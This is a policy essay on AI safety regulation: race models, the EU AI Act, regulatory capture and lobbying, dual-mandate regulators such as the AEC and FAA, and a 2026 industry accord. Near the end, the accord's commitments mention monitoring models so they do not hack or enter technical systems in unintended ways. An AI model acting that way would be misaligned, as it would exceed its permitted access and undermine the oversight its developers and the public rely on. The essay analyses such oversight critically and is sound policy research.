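These results depend heavily on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own average gains. They show that sharing a setback among the racers doesn't change the results for short races, but the public isn't a racer. Suppose that each setback also costs outsiders h times what a safe developer earns. Safety is then better for everyone combined when:

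p > (s − 1)/(s + h)

With s = 1.5 and h = 10, the limit falls from 33% to about 4%. A risk that developers would rightly accept for themselves can be far too high for everyone else. The model is useful as a warning against restraining harmless work, but it is a poor guide to how much risk society should accept from a technology that could kill bystanders. It would also be hard for regulators to apply, because they would need to know how risky unsafe work is, how much time it saves and how long the race will last.

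### The argument that AI regulation is unsafe

Tabarrok doubts that governments would use such knowledge well even if they had it. He distinguishes misuse, in which people do harm with AI, from misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human interests. He expects governments to handle both badly because officials compete with foreign militaries, reward small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, and seldom answer for harm that occurs after the next election or in other countries.

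He supports this with examples of how governments have handled other long-term problems. They leave debts to future generations and subsidise fossil fuels despite the harm to the climate. They regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while racing to build nuclear weapons. By analogy, he expects them to restrict beneficial AI and exempt the military systems he considers most dangerous. Campaigners who frighten politicians about AI might therefore strengthen the wrong policies.

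Tabarrok's main example of advocacy that backfired is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. He regards it as a triumph for environmentalists that now obstructs clean energy, and says it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms. Replying to critics, he argued that even a campaign for specific rules can backfire, because others can use the new powers for their own ends.

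Independent research supports part of this. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford studied large energy and transport projects that completed a full environmental review between 2010 and 2018, and found that opponents took nearly two-thirds of the solar projects to court, a higher share than for pipelines. But the legal scholar David Adelman found that only a small share of American wind and solar projects needed a full federal review, since most stand on private land. The claim about exemptions is also too strong. Congress created exclusions for some oil and gas drilling in 2005, but the Department of Energy has had exclusions for certain solar and small wind projects since 2011. NEPA has delayed some clean energy projects, but it is not the main obstacle for most of them.

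The nuclear comparison is weaker. The United States built its first bombs before it had a civilian nuclear industry to regulate, so strict rules for power stations cannot have caused the arms race. Governments can decide separately whether to restrict companies and whether to give the armed forces more money. Since the armed forces use commercial models, limits on commercial development may also slow military AI.

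Some critics go further and argue that regulation should aim to slow AI down. They reason that if the technology is likely to cause human extinction, an agency that mostly creates delay would do more good than harm. This argument convinces only people who already consider extinction likely, and it fails if the rules exempt the most dangerous projects.

The best evidence against Tabarrok's argument comes from laws passed since he wrote in 2024. CSIS compared six American state bills on frontier AI, including laws enacted in California and New York. All six cover cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and most also cover loss of control over AI. Legislators can evidently write a law about catastrophic risk without it becoming a law about royalties. However, they achieved this precision by accepting weaker duties. California and New York mainly require developers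 to publish and follow their own safety plans, and the stricter SB 1047 failed.

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, is puzzled that writers who say they want narrow rules against AI disasters so often oppose the actual bills. His criticism applies less to Tabarrok, who doubts the whole approach, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts that the danger is real and still compares each bill with an ideal law that no legislature is considering.

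### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. Acemoglu and Lensman see their model as support for this approach, because the proposal restricts AI where the damage could be greatest. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and CSIS describes how the EU scrambled in 2023 to change the bill to cover generative models.

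The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The original Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about two-thirds of that, so it falls below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous, which partly makes up for computing power being a weak measure of risk.

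The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell whether officials will use these powers against serious dangers or concentrate on missing paperwork, which is easier to prove.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The ban isn't a mistake, since such images seriously harm their victims, but it fits the pattern in which a visible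 abuse produces a quick rule while rules against less visible harms, such as biased hiring systems, take longer.

Some of the Act's shortcomings come from poor targeting. Winter and Bullock praise its provisions for updates but object that the core definitions are fixed in the statute. The Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, so someone has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one with duties of its own. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use another proxy for this, whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation, but a developer could remove a model's safeguards with far less.

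The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. Enforcing the duties anyway would have left companies guessing, and small ones could least afford the lawyers. The problem was mainly delay, since European officials had set a date for the rules without making sure that the standards bodies could meet it.

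Lobbying also played some part. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause. Their request may not have caused the postponement, since the missing standards gave officials a sufficient reason. Dropping a requirement that companies could have met would be stronger evidence of influence. New York's RAISE Act may be closer to that. CSIS reports that its sponsors dropped mandatory outside evaluation after fierce opposition, although legislators might also have doubted that there were enough qualified evaluators.

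The causes also reinforce each other. A poorly targeted definition takes longer to turn into workable standards, and each month of delay gives companies another chance to ask for changes. Finishing the standards sooner would probably have helped the high-risk rules more than tighter limits on lobbying, because companies would have lost their best argument for a pause.

### Building capacity before imposing heavy rules

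Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing for it. They start from the possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can yet write good detailed rules for such a technology, but a government that waits until the danger is obvious to start preparing will be too late, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

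Under these proposals, developers would report test results and security measures to the government and publish whatever is not sensitive. Whistleblowers could warn officials of serious dangers even when no one had broken a law. Governments would test models themselves, support independent evaluators, set security standards and hire more experts than they currently need. A reserve of private specialists could help in an emergency.

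Most of these measures would cost companies little, and taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock also argue that spending on a particular measure would be justified even if it had only a 5% chance of making the transition go better and would otherwise be wasted.

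This reasoning supports a large but limited budget. A 5% chance of a small improvement may be worth less than a 5% chance of a large one, and governments compete for the same few experts that safety teams need. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that officials with new powers might see a need for regulation everywhere, or use those powers against political enemies. Their safeguards would be oversight by elected officials and avoiding broad new emergency powers. These protect the public less well if the elected officials themselves abuse the new powers.

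The proposal would correct several causes of poor targeting. Experts inside government could tell a serious hazard from a frightening headline, and regular reports would give them evidence before an incident. Agencies could also update thresholds without waiting for the legislature. Officials could better judge whether they faced the kind of race that, in Han and colleagues' model, needs restraint.

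But if Callander is right, waiting to regulate favours the industry. A government might spend five years learning which rule it needs, and by then companies could be able to block it. Winter and Bullock observe that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so even a small group of opponents without much power could stop another one. Companies also have good reason to welcome a plan that starts with a few reports and postpones costly duties. Their support makes the plan easier to pass, but it is little evidence that they would accept the duties later.

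Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs, which could meet much of this objection. For example, a legislature could require independent testing and a temporary halt to release as soon as any model proved able to carry out a major cyber-attack alone. Companies might accept such a law now, while the condition seems remote, and if they objected later they would have to get it repealed rather than just block a new one. The condition would still need a reliable test and an agency able to run it. A government that passes the rule before building this capacity may have to postpone it, as with Europe's high-risk duties.

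## How companies capture AI rules and collect rents

A company that expects a new AI rule can try to stop it, weaken it, or shape it so that rivals bear more of the cost. Economists and political scientists have studied these tactics in other industries for more than fifty years. Their work explains why capture happens and what someone alleging it must prove.

### Where the theory comes from

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want the state to regulate them because it can subsidize them, fix their prices, hold back substitutes for their products and keep out new competitors. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a single new trunk airline since the board was created in 1938. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his general conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry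 and designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Industries can win contests over regulation because their gains are concentrated in a few companies, while the losses are spread thinly across everyone else. Suppose a rule moves $200 million a year from 100 million consumers to four companies. Each company gains $50 million a year, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while each consumer loses only $2, too little to make learning about the rule worth the time.

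Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States whose farmers had many trucks tended to allow heavier loads. Limits tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed most directly with trucks.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, added a second group in his 1983 article on "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because legal shops were closed. The two groups never had to meet, but the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for a law that also enriched the bootleggers.

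The bootleggers' influence often shows more in a rule's form than in its aim. In the late 1970s the US government in effect required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to keep customers who might otherwise have switched to low-sulphur western coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let each power station choose the cheaper method.

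The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison doesn't imply that they are dishonest, and it leaves open whether the danger they warn about is real. The bootleggers can be groups other than AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists others whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, health care providers, schools and media companies. For instance, a rule that a lawyer must approve every will drafted by AI would protect clients from mistakes, but it would also shield lawyers from competition. The paper also notes that capture need not involve corruption.

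These theories make capture easy to suspect, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm but helps the public less than it would have without the industry's influence. The remedy for weak capture is usually to repair the rule, because repealing it would leave the public worse off.

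### Excluding rivals and blocking rules

Most public warnings about capture in AI concern rules that shut out competitors. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power and probably fail to make anyone safer. Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. It describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Metcalf's argument is a reason to design safety rules carefully, but it does not show that companies have captured any particular rule.

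Companies can also capture policy by blocking a useful rule or making it ineffective, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. This does not harm competitors, but it leaves the public exposed to the danger the rule was meant to address.

Exclusion and corrosion call for opposite remedies. A legislature that fears exclusion should lighten the burden on small companies, while one that fears corrosion should make duties harder to escape. Dickinson's solution addresses only exclusion. He argues that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench incumbents, so he would rely instead on long-standing general law, such as fraud, contract and negligence. But that would also suit an industry that wants no new duties. General law also mostly compensates victims afterwards, which is little use if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

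### How a safety rule can create rent

A rule that costs an incumbent money can still raise its profits. In a hypothetical market, a large developer sells 900,000 subscriptions to its AI system and a small one sells 100,000. Both charge $200 a year and spend $120 to serve each customer, so the large developer earns $72 million a year and the small one $8 million.

A new rule requires every developer, whatever its size, to run safety tests that cost $10 million a year. The small developer would lose $2 million a year, so it leaves the market. Its customers move to the large developer, which no longer has a competitor and raises its price by $10. The large developer then earns $90 a year from each of a million customers, or $90 million. After paying for the tests, it has $80 million, which is $8 million more than before the rule.

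| Rule | Large developer's profit | Small developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $72 million | $8 million |
| Tests costing each developer $5 million | $67 million | $3 million |
| Tests costing each developer $10 million | $80 million | Leaves the market |
| Tests costing each developer $20 million | $70 million | Leaves the market |
| $10 million tests, with small developers exempt | $62 million | $8 million |
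| State tests both models, funded by a 10% charge on revenue | $54 million | $6 million |

The large developer profits from the rule only if the tests cost between $8 million and $18 million. Below that range, its rival survives and both developers pay for the tests. Above it, the tests cost more than the large developer gains from having the market to itself. An incumbent seeking rents would therefore support some safety rules and fight others, depending on how much they cost to follow.

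A rule that creates rent can still be worth having. If the tests prevent $40 million of harm a year, they are worth more than the $10 million they cost, even though customers also pay the large developer an extra $10 million. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, someone alleging capture would need to show that the developer had pushed the government away from a better rule. The 10% charge in the last row of the table could be such a rule. It raises $18 million from the large developer and $2 million from the small one, and this money pays for both sets of tests and keeps both developers in business.

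A size threshold removes the barrier to entry. If the rule exempts developers with revenue below $50 million, the small developer keeps its $8 million and the large one earns $62 million a year, $18 million less than it would under the same rule without the exemption. Much of the lobbying may therefore be about the threshold.

However, the threshold makes growth more expensive. A developer just below it has almost 250,000 customers and makes a profit of about $20 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it must pay $10 million for tests and needs another 125,000 customers to get back to the same profit. Some developers might prefer to stay small or sell themselves to the incumbent. The exemption also leaves small developers' models untested, which is a serious gap if a cheap model can be dangerous.

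The example leaves out investors, who often fund AI companies through years of losses. A small developer with good prospects could raise money to pay for the tests. The rule would then be most likely to drive out companies that investors already doubted.

### What policy experts feared

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked people close to American AI policy how companies influence it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, a few of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

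Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that companies were using it to keep rivals out. One said that AI companies did not yet have enough commercial success to want such protection, which is a weaker argument now that the leading developers sell their models on a large scale. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry did not matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The $10 million of tests in the example would add only 1% to that cost. This objection is strong for frontier developers, but a rule that also covered companies adapting existing models could still drive some of those companies out of the market.

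The experts described several ways to weaken a rule, such as exempting particular companies or leaving the industry to regulate itself. One feared that legislators would shift duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) supports this concern with a theoretical model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI and specialists adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than having no standard, probably because the creator does less safety work when the law obliges the specialists to make up the difference.

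Experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies influence which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal. They tell officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, for example, or present their own voluntary safety policies as a model for the law. They may also draw officials into technical detail. A former congressional staff member compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily.

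Participants in thirteen interviews by Wei and colleagues identified direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, as important. Trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Large members may have more say over an association's position, so officials may mistake the view of a few companies for an industry consensus. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

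Ten interviews covered influence over academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power. Nine covered control of information, such as OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Experts disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of people between government and industry. One recalled that a senior aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had moved to Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This suggests that Microsoft had access, but it doesn't show that the company changed a policy.

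The interview counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, which may differ from how well it works. Company staff might have described the same meetings as an attempt to prevent technical mistakes. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is necessary because companies know things officials need to know.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues caution against saying so while the debate continues. The interviews also show why Carpenter and Moss's standard is hard to meet. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, competitiveness and legal certainty. People who prioritize innovation and people who prioritize safety may therefore disagree about whether dropping a testing requirement serves the public or is a sign of capture.

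### What news coverage can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* they describe capture by large AI companies, with the help of governments, as an emergency. They drew on earlier research and ten months of weekly news discussions to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

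They then applied the list to 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had assembled. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. Two members of the team read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they found. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

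The final count was 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common categories were influence over public debate and evasion of the law. Almost half the articles included an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape.

The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the team's own collection, which it had deliberately built from articles about regulation and capture, but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The Reuters articles better reflect ordinary coverage, although the search for them favoured headlines with words such as "regulation" or "antitrust" or the names of large AI companies.

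Many of the 27 mechanisms also fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company can break copyright law without influencing the people who wrote or enforce it. Exaggerating what a product can do may simply be advertising. An official who says a rule would harm competitiveness may have adopted the industry's view or reached the same conclusion independently.

Journalists also rarely learn of the most successful private lobbying, and they are more likely to report a fight over a rule than a rule that passed quietly and worked. A count of articles therefore cannot show how often companies succeed or what a rule would have contained without their influence. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. The list of mechanisms is most useful to investigators, who could check which ones affected a particular rule.

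### What companies put in writing

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it binding, which leaves a written record of what companies said. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses such comments to test the theory of information capture, which holds that well-resourced companies gain control by supplying more technical material than anyone else can produce or check.

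The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a check against comments they had labelled by hand, about 80% of the extracted citations were correct.

Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites.

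Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies describing their experience and leaving the legal argument to their associations.

Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other organisations did, as an earlier study had found in public health, but they found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities and civil society groups, produced more than half of all self-citations. However, 64% of the businesses' self-cited research had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

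These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with citations. They are weaker evidence about companies' influence, because an agency may learn more from one company's unpublished test results than from twenty academic references. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to comments, so they may have missed some of the evidence companies supplied. The research they cite on whether comments change rules at all is mixed. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

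Companies can also influence oversight by defining what counts as safe. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, cited by Tran and colleagues, show how technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a developer might design a test for dangerous biological knowledge, pass it, and propose it to legislators as the legal standard. If the test misses an important danger, the law will miss it too. But the developer's test may be the best available, in which case refusing to use it would make nobody safer. Much depends on whether outsiders can examine the test and replace it when they find a better one.

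The AI Now Institute criticizes the language of safety more broadly, arguing that attention to existential risk drew governments closer to AI companies and away from harms that were already happening. It adds that most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and industry-led. But government testers could hardly have avoided working with the companies that owned the models, so the collaboration alone does not prove that the companies controlled the results.

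### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying on AI grew quickly once governments began to consider regulation. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures show who had access to officials, but the lobbyist count doesn't distinguish lobbyists who mentioned AI once from those who worked on nothing else.

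Election spending has since become a larger part of the contest. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. It opposes state AI laws that it considers burdensome, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are only part of the AI money in the election, but they show that AI companies and their investors are funding opposing policies, so a large donation is not enough to establish what the industry as a whole wants.

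Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund after he had won the election. Birhane and colleagues mistakenly describe these as campaign donations from the four companies. The gifts may have bought goodwill, but they could not have helped elect him. Elon Musk's spending of about $250 million on pro-Trump groups before the election could have, although Musk had many interests besides AI.

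A company's spending shows how much it thinks is at stake, which may be far more than the spending achieves. A $125 million campaign against a law that would cost an industry $1 billion a year pays for itself within a year if it cuts the chance of the law passing by 12.5 percentage points, so the industry could spend that money sensibly and still lose. A company might also get what it wants without spending anything, because legislators already agree with it or, as Callander argues, because they fear its growing political power.

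To link money to capture, an investigator would need to trace a particular provision. Donation records supply only part of the useful evidence, which would include a company's proposed wording, a legislator's adoption of it, the donations or meetings in between, and an independent assessment of how the change affected the public.

### Why companies ask for regulation

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. On his account, Anthropic would be the large developer in the earlier example, which supports a costly rule to remove its smaller rival.

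Sacks was a venture capitalist, and the accusation could benefit investors in start-ups if it persuaded politicians that safety rules were a trick by incumbents. Wei and colleagues note more generally that some companies allege capture when doing so seems to serve their own interests. This is a reason to check the claim against evidence, as one would check Anthropic's account of itself.

Another explanation is that common rules relieve competitive pressure. In the earlier example of a race, a speed cap on both firms left each better off. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* reports a similar result for a model's creator and the specialists who adapt it. Suitable standards for both act as a commitment that neither could make alone, and can improve both safety and performance. A company can therefore profit from a rule that keeps no one out of the market.

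Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested motives that fit neither explanation neatly. One thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. Another said large companies might want the law to require what they already do, because this would cost them little and force competitors to spend more. Such a rule would make careless developers safer and give the careful company an advantage.

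A company's call for regulation may also be weak evidence that it wants to be regulated. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later the company was lobbying against California's SB 1047, a modest safety bill. A company risks nothing by asking for rules in general if it expects the legislature to do nothing. Support for a specific bill that is close to passing is much better evidence.

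Details of that kind can help to separate the two main explanations:

| Proposal or result | A company that wants to exclude rivals | A company that wants relief from competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for small developers | Opposes it | Accepts it if small developers do not affect its pace |
| Charges that rise with revenue | Prefers a fixed cost for everyone | Accepts either |
| Outside inspection of all large developers | Resists it as an extra cost to itself | Wants it, because rivals could otherwise cheat |
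| What happens after the rule passes | Fewer new companies, little extra testing | Longer testing by all large developers |

The 2025 California law that Anthropic backed is some evidence against Sacks's version. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in reply, its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company trying to burden start-ups would be unlikely to choose a law that spares most of them. Sacks could answer that start-ups still have to pay lawyers to keep track of many different state laws, including those that exempt them. Anthropic may also have wanted to raise costs for its large rivals, since it already published safety policies of the kind the law requires.

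The fight over SB 1047 is harder to interpret. Because the bill covered only very expensive models, its costs would have fallen on the largest developers. A company that wanted to exclude start-ups, or that simply disliked regulation, would have had no reason to support it. A developer that wanted relief from racing its closest rivals should have been more interested, because the bill would have bound them too. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, which Sacks accuses of driving state regulation, gave the bill only weak support. It first opposed the bill and then, after amendments, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but that it was not certain.

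OpenAI's conduct in Europe also fits badly with a plan to exclude rivals. According to *reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the company lobbied the EU not to classify GPT as high-risk. Strict duties for every such model might have hurt smaller developers more than OpenAI. But like the large developer facing $20 million of tests, OpenAI may have judged that those duties would cost it more than it could gain from weaker competition.

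Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during Britain's 2023 AI summit, observed that challengers as well as incumbents were calling on governments to intervene. Challengers have no dominant position to protect, though they may hope the rules will restrain the leader.

The evidence here gives little support to the general claim that AI companies call for regulation to entrench themselves. Most of the documented lobbying aims to prevent or soften binding duties, which is also what the experts fear. Anthropic's support for some laws could reflect a wish to relieve competitive pressure or a wish to make rivals bear costs that it already bears. The amendments it requested in private would help tell these motives apart. If it tried to strengthen inspection and keep the exemption for small developers, the first motive would be more likely. If it asked for requirements that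 matched its own procedures and ruled out equally safe alternatives, Sacks would have a better case.

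## When the state promotes, sponsors and oversees the same companies

An official whose job is to make the AI industry grow may side with a company without being lobbied. A public body that must both promote and oversee an industry has a dual mandate. The politicians it answers to can count new investment and exports but not the accidents it prevented, so it tends to get more praise and funding for promotion than for oversight. It also relies on the companies for much of what it knows about the dangers. Finding a serious danger would discredit a project it has been recommending to the public.

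A hypothetical case shows how these pressures add up. Delaying a suspect model for repairs would cost the industry $100 million, and releasing it unrepaired might cause $2 billion of harm. An agency that counted both amounts in full would order the delay if the chance of harm was above 5%. If the agency's leaders instead get credit for all of the growth but expect blame for only half of the harm, which may come after they have left, they would order the delay only above 10%. If the delay would also cause the agency's own AI programme to lose support worth $150 million, the threshold rises to 25%. A company that privately puts the chance at 30% but reports 20% would then get its approval, although an agency that counted the industry's cost and the harm in full would order the delay even at 20%.

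A dual mandate also has advantages. An agency that promotes an industry attracts engineers, knows the companies well, and has a reason to notice a rule's drawbacks. A regulator held responsible only for accidents may be too cautious, because few people blame it when useful products arrive late.

### Nuclear power under one agency

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also built the country's nuclear weapons, responsible for both promoting the new industry and protecting the public from it. Three years later, a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the AEC estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. When the laboratory updated the study in 1964 and 1965, it found that an accident at the bigger reactors utilities wanted by then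 could be far worse. The AEC told Congress in general terms that the consequences might be greater, but it did not release drafts of the update until 1973.

The AEC had already tried to separate regulation from promotion internally. From 1961 its regulatory staff reported directly to the commissioners instead of the general manager, who ran the promotional programmes. But the division that developed reactors still controlled most of the money for safety research and favoured work on a future type of reactor over questions about the ones under construction.

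One of those questions was whether emergency cooling would work. If a large pipe broke, pumps had to flood the reactor core before the fuel melted. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the model core. The AEC issued interim rules and defended them at public hearings that began in January 1972, where some of its own experts testified that they doubted the evidence. The AEC tightened the rules at the end of 1973. The dispute damaged its credibility, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010) by Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

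Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed in October 1974. In January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate energy agency took over development. Much of the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a commission appointed by President Carter found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

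The split removed the regulator's stake in the industry's growth, but it could not settle how cautious the regulator should be. In 2024, fifty years after the split, Congress ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Legislators evidently thought the regulator now paid too little attention to its benefits.

### Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX

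The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began with a duty to promote the industry it regulated. After a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in May 1996, Congress removed the word "promoting" from the agency's goals and made safety the highest priority, although the FAA must still encourage civil aviation. The agency still depended on manufacturers after the change. It lacked the engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf while Boeing continued to pay them.

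The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA did not reflect the change. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor data triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

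The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

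The committee also criticised some of the FAA's own decisions. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

Delegation was only one cause of the disaster. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company can deceive a fully independent regulator too, but delegation left FAA staff with less of the first-hand knowledge that might have exposed the deception. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who represents it and set penalties for managers who interfere with those representatives. Congress kept the delegation system because the FAA still could not do all of the work alone.

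### The text of the White House Accord

The United States has never had an AI agency with a formal dual mandate, but in the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration gave the job of supervising AI companies' safety promises to officials whose stated goal was American leadership in AI.

Those promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the document, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It commits each company to four layers of control:

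1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to stop models hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
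4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The four layers resemble a large bank's risk management. Each one checks the layer before it, which should help in a company where engineers are under pressure to release a model. But the last layer is the company's own board, whose directors have a duty to shareholders who may lose money from a delay. None of the layers requires a company to postpone a release, publish an audit or send the results to the government.

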